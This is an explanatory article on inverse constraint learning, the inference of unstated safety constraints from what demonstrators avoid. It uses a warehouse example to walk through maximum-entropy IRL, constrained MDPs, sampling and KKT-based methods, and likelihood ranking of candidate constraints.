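# Inverse constraint learning: inferring unstated safety requirements from what demonstrators avoid

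## Demonstrations, rewards and unstated constraints

Inverse constraint learning (ICL) is a family of methods in machine learning and control theory that infer rules from behaviour. The learner receives recordings of people or machines doing a task, usually along with the task's rewards, and works out which places or actions the demonstrators treated as off limits. Researchers hope to give robots and other automated systems the safety requirements that nobody wrote down.

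A small warehouse will serve as the example throughout. Workers carry goods from a loading dock to a packing bench, and a storage bay lies directly between the two. The trip would take 4 minutes through the bay, but the workers always walk around it, so the trip takes 6. A robot that will take over some of the carrying has a record of their routes that doesn't include the reason for them. Either a weak floor or a clause in the insurance policy could explain the routes.

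A computer can work with this problem if the floor is divided into squares, each half a minute's walk across. A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the square on which the worker stands. An *action* is a choice available in that state, here a step to a neighbouring square. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions from dock to bench, and a recorded trajectory that completes the task is a *demonstration*. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state; "head for the bench, but turn left at the bay" is a policy in words. A *reward* is a number assigned to each state and action. If every step has a reward of −½, for the half minute it takes, the route across the bay totals −4 and the route around it −6, so a worker who cared only about time would cross the bay.

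These pieces, together with the probabilities of where each action leads, make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Many papers also shrink later rewards with a discount factor slightly below 1, but the warehouse example doesn't need one.

### Inverse reinforcement learning and its ambiguity

Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given a reward, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward that would make given behaviour optimal. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem for Markov decision processes (MDPs) and identified its main difficulty, that a large set of rewards fits the same policy, which they call degeneracy.

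In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so every route is optimal, including the workers' detour. The detour is also optimal under a reward that adds a bonus on the squares along it, or one that subtracts 3 points for entering the bay, since crossing would then total −7 against the detour's −6. More recordings do not resolve this ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, repeats Russell's 1998 observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

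Every IRL method needs a criterion for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Ng and Russell preferred the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from other policies. Abbeel and Ng (2004) described each trajectory by a few features, such as minutes walked or number of left turns, and looked for a policy whose average feature totals match the demonstrator's. But Ziebart, Maas and colleagues pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that many different mixtures of routes have the same averages. Of all the probability distributions over routes that match the averages, they chose the one with the greatest entropy, which adds no preference among routes beyond what the averages require.

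### The maximum-entropy formula

Much of ICL rests on the formula that comes out of this choice. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability that a demonstrator follows a trajectory $\xi$ as

$$P(\xi) = \frac{1}{Z}\, e^{\beta R(\xi)}\, \mathbb{1}(\xi)$$

Here $R(\xi)$ is the total reward of the trajectory. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\xi)$ equals 1 if the trajectory is possible in the MDP and 0 otherwise. $Z$ is the sum of $e^{\beta R}$ over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

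The remaining symbol, $\beta \geq 0$, is the rationality parameter, which sets how closely the demonstrator follows the reward. At $\beta = 0$ the reward has no influence and all routes are equally likely. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the demonstrator approaches a perfect optimiser. Suppose that the warehouse has only the two routes and that nothing rules out the bay. The detour takes 2 minutes longer than the crossing, so it is $e^{-2\beta}$ times as likely. Workers would take the detour on half their trips if $\beta = 0$, 27% if $\beta = 0.5$, 12% if $\beta = 1$, and about one in 400 if $\beta = 3$. How surprising the observed detours are therefore depends on $\beta$, which the recordings do not contain.

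The value of $\beta$ also has meaning only relative to the scale of the reward, because multiplying every reward by ten and dividing $\beta$ by ten leaves the predictions unchanged. Scobee and Sastry therefore drop $\beta$ after introducing it and absorb its effect into the reward. The original 2008 formula has no such parameter, since the size of the learned reward weights has the same effect.

The formula compares whole routes, so the number of available routes affects how likely each one is. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good paths between two points, two of which share their first stretch. Their model gives each path a probability of one third, whereas a model that assigns probabilities turn by turn gives the two overlapping paths a quarter each and the other path a half. If the warehouse had one 4-minute crossing and eight separate 6-minute detours, then at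 $\beta = 1$ the eight detours together would be more likely than the crossing, even if nothing prohibited the crossing.

The formula is exact only when each action has one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, the 2008 paper uses an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour.

The model had some early support as a description of how people behave. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, then used it to predict 7,403 trips left out of the fitting. The predicted routes shared 79% of their distance with the drivers' actual routes, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route, so assuming only that drivers want to save time was already enough to predict much of their routes. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the model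 has since become the usual starting point for learning constraints as well as rewards.

### Hard constraints and budget constraints

The warehouse workers may be doing something that no simple reward expresses well: saving time, subject to a prohibition. The standard model for this is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, take their definition from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. A CMDP is an MDP with two additions, a cost $c(s,a)$ for each state and action and a budget $\alpha \ge 0$. The best policy $\pi$ is the one that maximises expected total reward while keeping expected total cost within the budget:

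$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \alpha$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Suppose the step into the storage bay has a cost of 1 and every other step has a cost of 0. With a budget of 0.1, a policy may enter the bay on an average of one trip in ten. A worker in a hurry would use up that allowance, and the average trip would take 5.8 minutes. This is a *budget constraint*, which many papers call a soft constraint. It suits harms that add up and people tolerate in small amounts, such as wear on a machine.

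With a budget of zero the worker may never enter the bay, which makes the constraint *hard*. Because costs are never negative, their average can be zero only if every one of them is zero, leaving aside events of probability zero. If some other square carried a cost of −1, a policy could cross the bay, pass over that square and end with a total of zero. Liu and colleagues therefore require non-negative costs, and they define a hard constraint as one whose budget equals the lowest cost that any trajectory can have, which most papers set to zero.

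With a zero budget, the size of the cost no longer matters, so Anwar and colleagues replace the cost function with a set $\mathcal{C}$ of state-action pairs to which the policy must give probability zero. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) instead writes a hard constraint as $c(x_t,u_t) \le 0$ at every time step $t$, for state $x_t$ and action $u_t$. This $c$ may be negative inside the permitted region and is not summed over the trip.

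One recorded crossing in a hundred trips would rule out a hard constraint against crossing the bay but would be compatible with a budget of 0.1. A hard constraint also differs from a penalty in the reward, because no amount of time saved can outweigh a violation.

Scobee and Sastry distinguish hard constraints on states (the squares of the bay), actions (running, wherever the worker is) and features (any square with a wet floor, for instance). They give the example of a general model of cars that includes speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, a speed limit rules out states above 100 km/h, while a particular car's engine rules out accelerations above 4 m/s². The first limit is legal and the second is physical, but both enter the model in the same way. Likewise, a learned constraint on the storage bay would not show whether workers are forbidden to cross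 or unable to.

### The inverse problem

ICL solves the CMDP problem in reverse. It takes a set of demonstrations, usually the reward that the demonstrator was pursuing, and often some model of the environment, such as a map or a simulator, and infers a constraint. An agent pursuing the known reward under the learned constraint should behave as the demonstrator did. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, a 2025 paper on safe robot control, describes the training process this way. The clue to a constraint is a route that gives up known reward. For example, the workers spend 2 extra minutes per trip, which a prohibition on the bay would explain.

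Anwar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that earns reward for reaching a goal quickly. The quickest way is over the lower of two bridges. In the real world a lion sits on that bridge, but the agent trains in a simulator that has no lion. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge. By comparing the expert's longer route with the reward, the agent infers that it must keep off the lower bridge, even though it never learns about the lion.

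The reward has to be known because several combinations of reward and constraint explain the same behaviour, as Liu and colleagues note. A robot that did not know the workers wanted to be quick might conclude that they took the detour because they liked it best. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, give a similar reason for assuming that the learner knows the objective. Fixing the reward removes one source of ambiguity, but more than one constraint can still fit the recordings, including a rule against every square off the workers' own route.

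Anwar and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that most tasks have the form "do this while not doing these other things", and that the first half is often easy to write down. When it isn't, the learner may be able to infer the reward from earlier data. Scobee and Sastry first recorded people walking through an empty space, learned a reward from those walks, and then used it to detect an obstacle from later walks. A warehouse could learn a reward the same way if it had recordings from before the workers began to avoid the bay. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, a 2026 paper on learning from human preferences, argues that people's choices often reflect an unknown mixture of objectives, which nobody has separated into task and safety beforehand. This objection is reasonable outside simple cases like the warehouse, where the workers are clearly giving up time.

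Some methods need less input or produce a different output. Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger (2018), in *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task*, learn the objective and the constraints together from people moving one end of a jointed object while a robot shifts its position. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, observe rewards but not costs, and seek a policy that balances caution and reward. The table lists what five of the methods assume and return.

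| Method | Reward | Environment | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | Known for each task | Known dynamics and control limits | Unsafe set, on a grid |
| Scobee and Sastry | Known | Known, with finitely many states | Forbidden states, actions or features |
| Anwar and colleagues | Known | Simulator | Neural network that classifies state-action pairs |
| Menner and colleagues | Learned | Known or separately estimated dynamics | Objective and constraints |
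| Zhang and colleagues | Known in the main setting | Dynamics learned from the demonstrations | Parameters of a known formula, or a neural network |

### History and names

Scobee and Sastry trace the question of what a given behaviour optimises to Rudolf Kalman, who asked it about control laws in 1964. Ng and Russell extended the question to Markov decision processes in 2000, and Ziebart and colleagues added the maximum-entropy probability model in 2008. All of this work inferred objectives. Others had meanwhile learned constraints from demonstrations of single tasks, and in 2018 Chou and colleagues posed what they called the inverse constraint learning problem, for a constraint that several tasks share. Their method takes the objective as given and samples trajectories that do better on it than the demonstration; each of those must break some unknown constraint. Scobee and Sastry (preprint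 2019, published 2020) combined this idea with the maximum-entropy model, so that a learner could rank candidate constraints by how probable they make the demonstrations. Anwar and colleagues developed the first deep-learning version (preprint 2020, conference paper 2021). They replaced the list of candidates with a neural network, which allowed the method to handle continuous states and actions.

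The field has never agreed on a name. Zhang and colleagues divide it into constrained inverse optimal control and inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL). Methods of the first kind use the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which hold at the best solution of a constrained problem, and typically need known dynamics and a constraint of known form. ICRL methods use reinforcement learning and can handle unknown dynamics, but they usually require exploration that may itself be unsafe. The two categories overlap. The 2018 paper by Chou and colleagues uses the term "inverse constraint learning" (ICL), but the survey by Liu and colleagues discusses it under inverse optimal control, and the method of Zhang and colleagues draws on both categories. ICL works well enough as a name for the whole field. Liu and colleagues warn that "constrained inverse reinforcement learning" refers to something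 else, learning a reward under constraints that the learner already has.

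## Why avoidance can reveal a prohibition

The warehouse workers' detour is informative only because it costs them time. The reasoning from the detour to a prohibition has four premises:

1. The workers come close to the best result they can get under a reward that the learner knows, which here is a short trip.
2. A better plan existed, and it broke no constraint that the learner already knew about.
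3. The workers knew of that plan and could have carried it out.
4. They did not take it.

The plan must therefore break a constraint that the learner does not yet know about.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, since people who want short trips will take a shorter one when they are free to. But the recordings show only that the workers did not cross the bay. The other premises come from the designer or from a model of the building. The conclusion is also limited to the crossing as a whole, because we can infer that at least one square on it is off limits but cannot yet tell which one.

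### Turning the argument into an algorithm

Chou and colleagues' 2018 method automates this argument. It scores trajectories by cost, which is reward with the sign reversed, so lower is better. The program samples lower-cost trajectories, which must have the same start and goal as the demonstration and stay within the known limits of the machine, such as how sharply a car can turn.

Finding the lower-cost trajectories is the hard part, because a machine that moves continuously usually has infinitely many of them. A plan for a car that adjusts its steering 20 times is a list of 20 numbers, or one point in a 20-dimensional space, and the lower-cost plans fill a region of that space. Chou and colleagues sample this region with *hit-and-run sampling*. The program starts from a plan inside the region, moves a random distance in a random direction without leaving the region, and repeats. In the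 long run the samples spread evenly over the region. When the region is an ellipsoid, as it is for linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, a quadratic equation gives the limits of each move. For irregular regions, the program tries a distance and narrows the range whenever the move would leave the region, which is slower. Collecting 10,000 trajectories for a simple car model took two hours on a laptop.

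The next step looks for an unsafe set that fits both kinds of trajectory. The program divides the space into cells and gives each cell $z$ a label $O(z)$, equal to 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is allowed. The labels must satisfy

$$\sum_{z \in D_j} O(z) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{z \in U_k} O(z) \ge 1$$

for every demonstration $D_j$ and every cheaper trajectory $U_k$. In words, a demonstration passes through no forbidden cell, and a cheaper trajectory passes through at least one. Because the labels are whole numbers, this is an *integer program*, a type of problem for which standard solvers exist.

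A long trajectory adds little to the second condition. The warehouse crossing takes eight steps, so it passes through seven squares between the dock and the bench. If no recorded route touches any of the seven, inferring that at least one is forbidden rules out only the labelling in which all seven are allowed, which is one of 128 possible labellings.

Shorter segments are far more informative. Suppose that a worker on another errand walks down an aisle and steps around a single square, going left, forward, forward and right. That takes four steps instead of the two needed to go straight through. The program can replace this segment with the straight path and keep the rest of the recorded route. The new route is shorter, and the worker has walked on every square of it except one, so that square must be forbidden. This inference excludes half of all the labellings. It works for any quantity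 the worker minimizes that adds up over the steps, because reducing it on one segment reduces the total for the route.

Many labellings usually remain, so a solver that returns one has chosen arbitrarily. Chou and colleagues therefore test cells one at a time. They force a cell to be allowed and ask the solver whether any labelling still satisfies all the conditions. If none does, the cell is *guaranteed unsafe*. This takes one run per cell, or fewer if the program skips cells that demonstrations cross, without listing every possible labelling. The guarantee requires that no cell contains both safe and unsafe points, and that the time steps are fine enough for a sampled trajectory not to jump over a cell. A designer who prefers a single complete map can instead ask for the labelling in which neighbouring cells agree most often, which often looks better but has no guarantee.

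### Counting the possibilities on a small grid

Chou and colleagues use a 5 by 5 grid to show the value of the shorter trajectories. A traveller can move to any of the eight neighbouring cells and wants the shortest path. The unsafe set is U-shaped. Before any demonstration there are $2^{25}$ candidate sets, about 33.6 million, since each cell is either forbidden or allowed. The grid is small enough to list all the shorter routes, so this example needs no sampling.

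| Demonstrations | Candidate sets left, using the demonstrations alone | Candidate sets left, using the shorter routes as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

A demonstration on its own can only clear the cells it crosses. The first crosses seven, leaving 18 cells undetermined and $2^{18}$ ways to label them. The first four together clear 17 cells, so there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to label the other eight. The shorter routes that the demonstrators avoided reduce these to three.

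All three remaining sets forbid the same six of the eight open cells. Of the other two cells, one set forbids only the first, another forbids only the second, and the last forbids both. To tell which set is right, the learner would need a shorter route on which one of these two cells was the only cell that could be forbidden. Chou and colleagues report that no task on this grid provides one. Every shorter route through one uncertain cell also passes through the other, or through a cell already known to be forbidden, which is enough to explain why nobody took it. More demonstrations of the same kind would therefore leave the same three candidates.

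The third and fourth demonstrations each clear only two more cells, which divides the counts in both columns by four. The first two tasks had already shown everything the shorter routes could reveal about the forbidden cells.

### Demonstrators who fall short of the best plan

People rarely find the cheapest route exactly, and a route that beats a clumsy demonstration may be perfectly permissible. Chou and colleagues handle this with a bound. They assume that a demonstration $\hat\xi$ costs at most $1+\delta$ times as much as the best permitted trajectory $\xi^*$:

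$$c(\hat\xi) \le (1+\delta)\, c(\xi^*)$$

The best permitted trajectory then has a cost of at least $c(\hat\xi)/(1+\delta)$, so any trajectory with a lower cost must be forbidden. The workers' detour takes 6 minutes. If $\delta$ is 0.2, routes under 5 minutes are forbidden, including the 4-minute crossing. If $\delta$ is 0.5, the threshold drops to 4 minutes, and the learner can no longer infer that the crossing is forbidden.

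To test the approach on human behaviour, Chou and colleagues recorded steering commands in a driving simulator, where the task was to drive around an orange box and then between some trees. For a demonstration of cost $c$, they treated every trajectory costing less than $0.9c$ as certainly unsafe. Between $0.9c$ and $c$, the probability of being unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0, so a trajectory costing $0.95c$ counted as unsafe with probability one half. The program then estimated a probability for each cell instead of a yes or no. The resulting map had the largest error of any experiment in the paper, which they attribute to trajectories that may have the wrong label.

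Using the figure of 0.9 means assuming that each driver's route costs at most about 11% more than the best permitted route. If a driver's route cost 15% more than the best permitted one, the learner would treat permitted routes costing between $0.87c$ and $0.9c$ as certainly unsafe. The recordings cannot correct this, because the learner would need to know the best permitted route to measure how far the driver was from it.

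Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, applied the same cut-off to demonstrations by people moving a seven-jointed robot arm in virtual reality. Imperfect demonstrations can produce contradictions, where a trajectory inferred to be unsafe passes only through places that other demonstrations show to be safe. The program therefore looks for a constraint that agrees with as many of the inferred trajectories as possible and drops the rest. With few demonstrations, it forbade too wide a range for one of the angles at which the arm could hold an object. They attribute this to the time steps and to imperfect knowledge of the bound. The fifth demonstration happened to use the extreme values of that angle and removed most of the error.

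In the maximum-entropy model, each shortcut a demonstrator doesn't take adds some evidence for a constraint. This graded approach describes human imperfection less crudely than a fixed cut-off does.

### A reward that differs from the demonstrator's

Whether a plan is better depends on the demonstrator's own preferences. Suppose the corridor around the bay passes a coffee machine, and the workers value the coffee more than the 2 minutes they would save by crossing. Crossing is then not the better plan for them. A learner that assumes they care only about time will still conclude that some square on the crossing is forbidden, and the robot will avoid the bay unnecessarily. The test for guaranteed unsafe cells doesn't prevent this mistake, because it assumes the given cost function is correct.

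A designer who is unsure of the cost function can allow for several possibilities. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, search over costs and constraints together and call a state guaranteed unsafe only if it is unsafe under every cost they consider possible. They tested this on paths around a box, with two sets of possible costs. In the smaller set, the cost had two unknown weights, one for horizontal and one for vertical movement, each between −5 and 5. The larger set had 20 unknown weights, all positive.

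The method recovered the box completely with the larger set and learned nothing with the smaller one. A traveller with negative weights wants the longest possible path, so the detours around the box make sense for that traveller even if no box exists. Which motives the designer can rule out therefore matters much more than how many weights are unknown. In the warehouse, a designer who is sure that the workers want short trips does not need to know how much they value a minute. The coffee machine would be a more serious problem, because it adds a motive that no weight on time can represent.

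### Plans the demonstrator did not know about or could not carry out

The workers may never have discovered that the bay has a door at the far end. Or they may still walk around the bay out of habit because it was closed for repairs last year. The learner would then infer a prohibition that never existed or one that has ended.

The formal method has no separate term for ignorance or habit. If a worker's route is 50% longer than the best, the method does not distinguish between not knowing about the far door and knowing every door but dawdling. Dawdling varies from trip to trip, so the quickest of many recordings gives a fair idea of what the workers can do. But if the workers all lack the same piece of knowledge, a thousand recordings are no better than one. Recordings from someone who has learned about the door would help much more, since a single crossing shows that every square on its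 path is permitted.

The experiments provide little evidence about this problem. Many of the demonstrations, including the slope example below and the two-dimensional tests of the 2019 paper, came from software that worked from the true constraint. That software had information about the obstacle's location and the shorter path that a new employee might lack.

The requirement that the workers could have carried out the plan is easier to check, because the learner has a model of which movements are possible. But the model has to match the demonstrator. Suppose the workers push trolleys that are too wide for the far door, while the model describes people walking with empty hands. The learner would then mistake a limit of the trolleys for a constraint on the bay, and a robot that carries goods in its arms would follow that constraint unnecessarily.

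### How much of the unsafe set the argument can reach

Even when all the premises hold, better plans exist only in certain places, and this limits what a learner can prove. Suppose that the system moves a distance of at most $\Delta x$ in one time step. Chou and colleagues showed in 2018 that every state the method can guarantee to be unsafe lies within $\Delta x$ of the edge of the unsafe set. Writing $\mathcal{A}$ for the unsafe set and $\mathcal{A}_l$ for the part that the learner can prove unsafe, the result is

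$$\mathcal{A}_l \subseteq \{x \in \mathcal{A} : \text{the distance from } x \text{ to the edge of } \mathcal{A} \text{ is at most } \Delta x\}$$

A lower-cost trajectory than the demonstration shows only that at least one of its states is unsafe. To conclude that a particular state is unsafe, the learner must already know that all the others are safe, including those just before and after it. The unsafe state is therefore one step from a safe one, which puts it within $\Delta x$ of the edge of the unsafe region.

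In the warehouse, the workers' avoidance can prove at most that the outermost ring of squares in the bay is forbidden. Any route to the middle passes through the ring first, so a forbidden square in the ring could explain why the workers avoided that route. If time is continuous, a step has no length and the ring shrinks to the boundary line. Proving that the whole ring is forbidden would be enough to keep out a robot that moves no faster than the workers, since it would have to land on a forbidden square to get inside, but a faster robot could step over the ring.

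The learner rarely recovers the complete ring. When demonstrators minimize path length, no shortcut passes through just one square along the straight side of a bay. A worker walking beside the wall is already taking a straight line, and stepping into the bay and out again would make the trip longer. The 5-by-5 grid has the same limitation, since both of its undecidable cells lie in the outer ring of the U. Restrictive dynamics also reduce what the method can prove. If a vehicle has only one way to get from one point to the next, there are no alternatives to compare with the route it took.

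Assumptions about the shape of the unsafe set can fill in the rest. The 2019 method of Chou and colleagues describes the set by a formula, such as a rectangle with unknown sides. If several points must lie inside the rectangle, so must everything between them, including places that no trajectory has visited. The program can then classify any location as guaranteed safe, guaranteed unsafe or undecided. These classifications depend on a suitable formula. In a test with a U-shaped set, which takes three rectangles to describe, the program added rectangles only as the data required them. While it was using two, it marked some safe places as unsafe, and adding the third corrected the error.

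A constraint on a feature can also apply more widely than a constraint on a location. In one of the 2018 experiments, a robot crossed hilly ground where it would slip on slopes of 0.05 or more. Chou and colleagues divided the possible slopes into cells, rather than the map, and recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration. A limit on slope applies to any hill the robot crosses.

### The local version of the argument

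The workers' behaviour can be informative even if they don't know every route through the building, as long as they would notice a small improvement to the route they already use. Someone who walks close along the edge of the bay could save time by moving a little nearer to the straight line, but doesn't. The *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions* make this idea precise. If the costs and constraints are smooth enough, these conditions hold at any plan that small permitted changes cannot improve.

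A string pulled tight between two nails, with a post in the way, behaves in a similar way. The string is straight until it meets the post, and the post pushes back on it at the points of contact. Anyone who could see the string but not the post could work out where the post was from the bend. For a plan $\xi$ with cost $c$ and a single unknown constraint $g(\xi) \le 0$, the conditions are

$$\nabla c(\xi) + \lambda\, \nabla g(\xi) = 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda\, g(\xi) = 0$$

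together with the constraint itself. The full version has similar terms for the known constraints and the dynamics. The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, which gives the direction of steepest increase. The number $\lambda$ is the *multiplier*, and it plays the part of the post's push. By the first equation, the pull towards a cheaper plan exactly balances the push of the constraint. By the last, either the multiplier is zero or the plan lies exactly on the boundary, where $g(\xi) = 0$. A positive multiplier therefore marks a point where the constraint presses on the plan.

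A planner normally knows $g$ and solves for $\xi$. In constraint inference, the plan is known and the learner solves for the constraint and its multipliers. Let $y$ be the number of squares the workers move sideways from the straight line between dock and bench. Each square adds one step out and one step back, or a minute in total, so the trip takes $4 + y$ minutes. Suppose the learner assumes that the workers must stay at least $b$ squares from the line, with $b$ unknown, so $g(y) = b - y$. The cost rises by 1 for each square and $g$ falls by 1, so the first equation becomes $1 - \lambda = 0$ and the multiplier is 1. Since it is not zero, the workers must be on the boundary. They walk at $y = 2$, so $b = 2$. The multiplier is also the number of minutes saved per trip by moving the boundary one square closer to the line.

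This calculation never compares the detour with the crossing, so it does not matter whether the workers knew about the far door, but the learner also finds out less. A rope stretched along the floor at $y = 2$ would explain the workers' route as well as a forbidden bay would, because a rope also prevents small moves towards the line. In 2020, Chou and colleagues gave a similar example, in which a line with no width could explain the paths around a box, so the learner could not guarantee that any area was unsafe. In another example, assuming that the obstacle was a box let the learner recover it entirely. They also proved that if the learner has every lower-cost trajectory, locally optimal demonstrations can never establish more unsafe states than globally optimal ones. In practice nobody has every lower-cost trajectory, and their local method learned more than sampling did on systems with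 complicated dynamics.

Real demonstrations seldom satisfy the KKT equations exactly, so most methods look for the constraint that comes closest to satisfying them. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) does this for constraints with straight boundaries. Its method starts with a guess at the constraint and solves for the multipliers, then fixes the multipliers and solves for the constraint, and keeps alternating. It adds further constraints one at a time until the remaining error stops falling by much. Zhang and colleagues train a neural network using the same conditions and computed alternatives that do better on the demonstrator's objective. Chou and colleagues point out that how far a plan is from optimal has no known general relation to the size of its error in the KKT equations, so the guarantees for exact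 demonstrations do not carry over to imperfect ones.

Demonstrations must touch a constraint to reveal it. Papadimitriou and Li show that if the program knows which recorded points touch a straight boundary, a few of them determine it exactly, as two points fix a line on a floor plan. Without contact, every multiplier is zero and the equations hold whether or not the constraint exists. The recordings would contain no sign of an open shaft in a corner of the warehouse where no errand goes. Papadimitriou and Li started their simulated trips where the trajectories would run into the constraints. In some runs with one noisy demonstration, the program still misplaced a boundary, and ten demonstrations gave better results.

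A learner that can request demonstrations can choose trips likely to touch the boundary of a prohibited area. The method in Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, keeps a range of plausible boundaries, finds a point where they disagree most, and picks a start and a goal so that the most efficient route should touch the boundary there. After the demonstrator makes the trip, the program updates its boundaries and chooses another. In simulations and on a physical robot arm, this located constraints more accurately than the same procedure with randomly chosen trips. In the warehouse, the learner could ask a worker to carry a box between two shelves on either side of a corner of the bay, where cutting the corner would save time.

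## How much support avoidance gives a constraint

Inferring a constraint from a better plan that the demonstrators didn't take gives a yes-or-no answer, and it requires a bound on how far they fall short of their best. A roughly efficient worker will sometimes pass up a shortcut for no reason, so it is useful to know how often this must happen before a prohibition becomes the better explanation. Scobee and Sastry answer this by calculating how probable the recorded demonstrations would be with and without the constraint.

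### The likelihood of the recordings

By Bayes' rule, the probability of a constraint $C$ given the demonstrations $\mathcal{D}$ is proportional to the prior probability of $C$ times $P(\mathcal{D} \mid C)$, the probability of the demonstrations if $C$ holds. Statisticians call this second factor the *likelihood*. Scobee and Sastry give every constraint the same prior probability, so only the likelihood matters for the ranking. For $N$ independent demonstrations $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_N$ that all respect $C$, the maximum-entropy formula gives

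$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid C) = \frac{1}{Z(C)^N} \prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{R(\xi_i)}$$

Here $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over the routes that $C$ permits, with $\beta$ absorbed into the reward $R$. If any demonstration violates $C$, the likelihood is zero.

The recorded routes have the same rewards whatever $C$ is, so the product never changes and only $Z(C)$ can raise the likelihood. A constraint takes routes out of this sum, and as the sum shrinks, each remaining route becomes more likely. Let $p$ be the probability that a demonstrator under no constraint would take one of the routes that $C$ removes. Then $Z(C)$ is $1-p$ times the original sum, and

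$$\frac{P(\mathcal{D} \mid C)}{P(\mathcal{D} \mid \text{no constraint})} = \frac{1}{(1-p)^N}$$

The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without excluding any demonstration. A rule against a route that nobody would have taken anyway has a $p$ near zero and a ratio near 1.

### Ten trips around the bay

Suppose the learner has ten recorded trips, all of which avoid the storage bay, and the only routes are the crossing and the detour. With $\beta = 1$, the strength of the evidence depends on how the two routes compare in length.

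| Crossing the bay would | Chance of avoiding it on one trip, with no constraint | Chance of avoiding it on all ten | Support for a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| save 2 minutes | 0.119 | 6 in 10 billion | 1.7 billion to 1 |
| take the same time | 0.5 | 1 in 1,024 | about 1,000 to 1 |
| take 5 minutes longer | 0.993 | 0.935 | 1.07 to 1 |

The ten recordings are identical in all three rows. If crossing would save $\Delta$ minutes, each trip that avoids the bay multiplies the odds of a constraint by $1 + e^{\beta\Delta}$, so the evidence grows with the reward the workers give up. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 takes four trips when crossing saves 2 minutes and about 1,030 when it adds 5 minutes.

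The middle row supports a constraint even though the routes are equal and workers give up nothing by avoiding the crossing. The likelihood treats ten avoided crossings like ten heads in a row, which is strong evidence against a fair coin. The guaranteed-unsafe test of Chou and colleagues would infer nothing from a tie, since neither route is better. The likelihood calculation assumes that each worker chooses afresh on every trip. If a foreman picked the route once and everyone has followed it since, the ten recordings contain one choice, and the support for a constraint falls to 2 to 1. In the first row, it would fall from 1.7 billion to 1 down to 8.4 to 1, which is still useful evidence but nowhere near proof.

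The value of $\beta$ also matters, especially where the evidence is weak. When the bay saves 2 minutes, a $\beta$ of 0.5 gives odds of about 500,000 to 1 and a $\beta$ of 3 gives about $10^{26}$ to 1, so a designer would reach the same conclusion either way. When the bay costs 5 extra minutes, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the odds from 1.07 to about 115 to 1, because workers that careless should sometimes have entered the bay if it were allowed. A learner that underestimates the demonstrators' efficiency will therefore infer prohibitions in places they had no reason to visit.

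### Choosing constraints without forbidding everything

A larger constraint removes more routes, so enlarging it never lowers the likelihood of the recordings as long as the recorded routes stay allowed. If the learner may forbid any set of state-action pairs, forbidding everything absent from the demonstrations always maximizes the likelihood. Suppose that the bay is already off limits and that workers choose at random among eight equally long detours. Ten trips will use about six of them on average. A rule that closes the other two makes the recordings 18 times as likely, although the workers avoided those two only by chance.

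Scobee and Sastry consider three ways to prevent this. A designer can restrict the search to a library of plausible constraints, which requires knowing what is plausible. The designer can also penalise large constraints, but the number of combinations to compare grows exponentially with the number of states, actions and features. They choose the third way, which is to add one small constraint at a time and stop early. (Recordings of several different tasks also help.) Each candidate forbids a single state, action or feature, and the program repeats the following steps:

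1. Compute how a noisily efficient demonstrator would behave under the constraints found so far.
2. For each candidate, compute the share of that demonstrator's routes that would contain it at least once.
3. Drop the candidates that appear in any recording, and pick the one with the largest share.
4. Add it if it improves the fit by more than a set threshold, and otherwise stop.

Counting the routes that visit a square at least once required a change to Ziebart and colleagues' published algorithm, which counts total visits. A route that visits a square five times would count five times in that algorithm, but forbidding the square removes only one route.

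Picking the best candidate at each step does not always give the best combination. The shortfall has a limit, which Scobee and Sastry take over from a classic puzzle called the maximum coverage problem, where the aim is to cover as much as possible with a fixed number of sets. After $i$ steps, the probability removed is at least

$$1 - \left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^i$$

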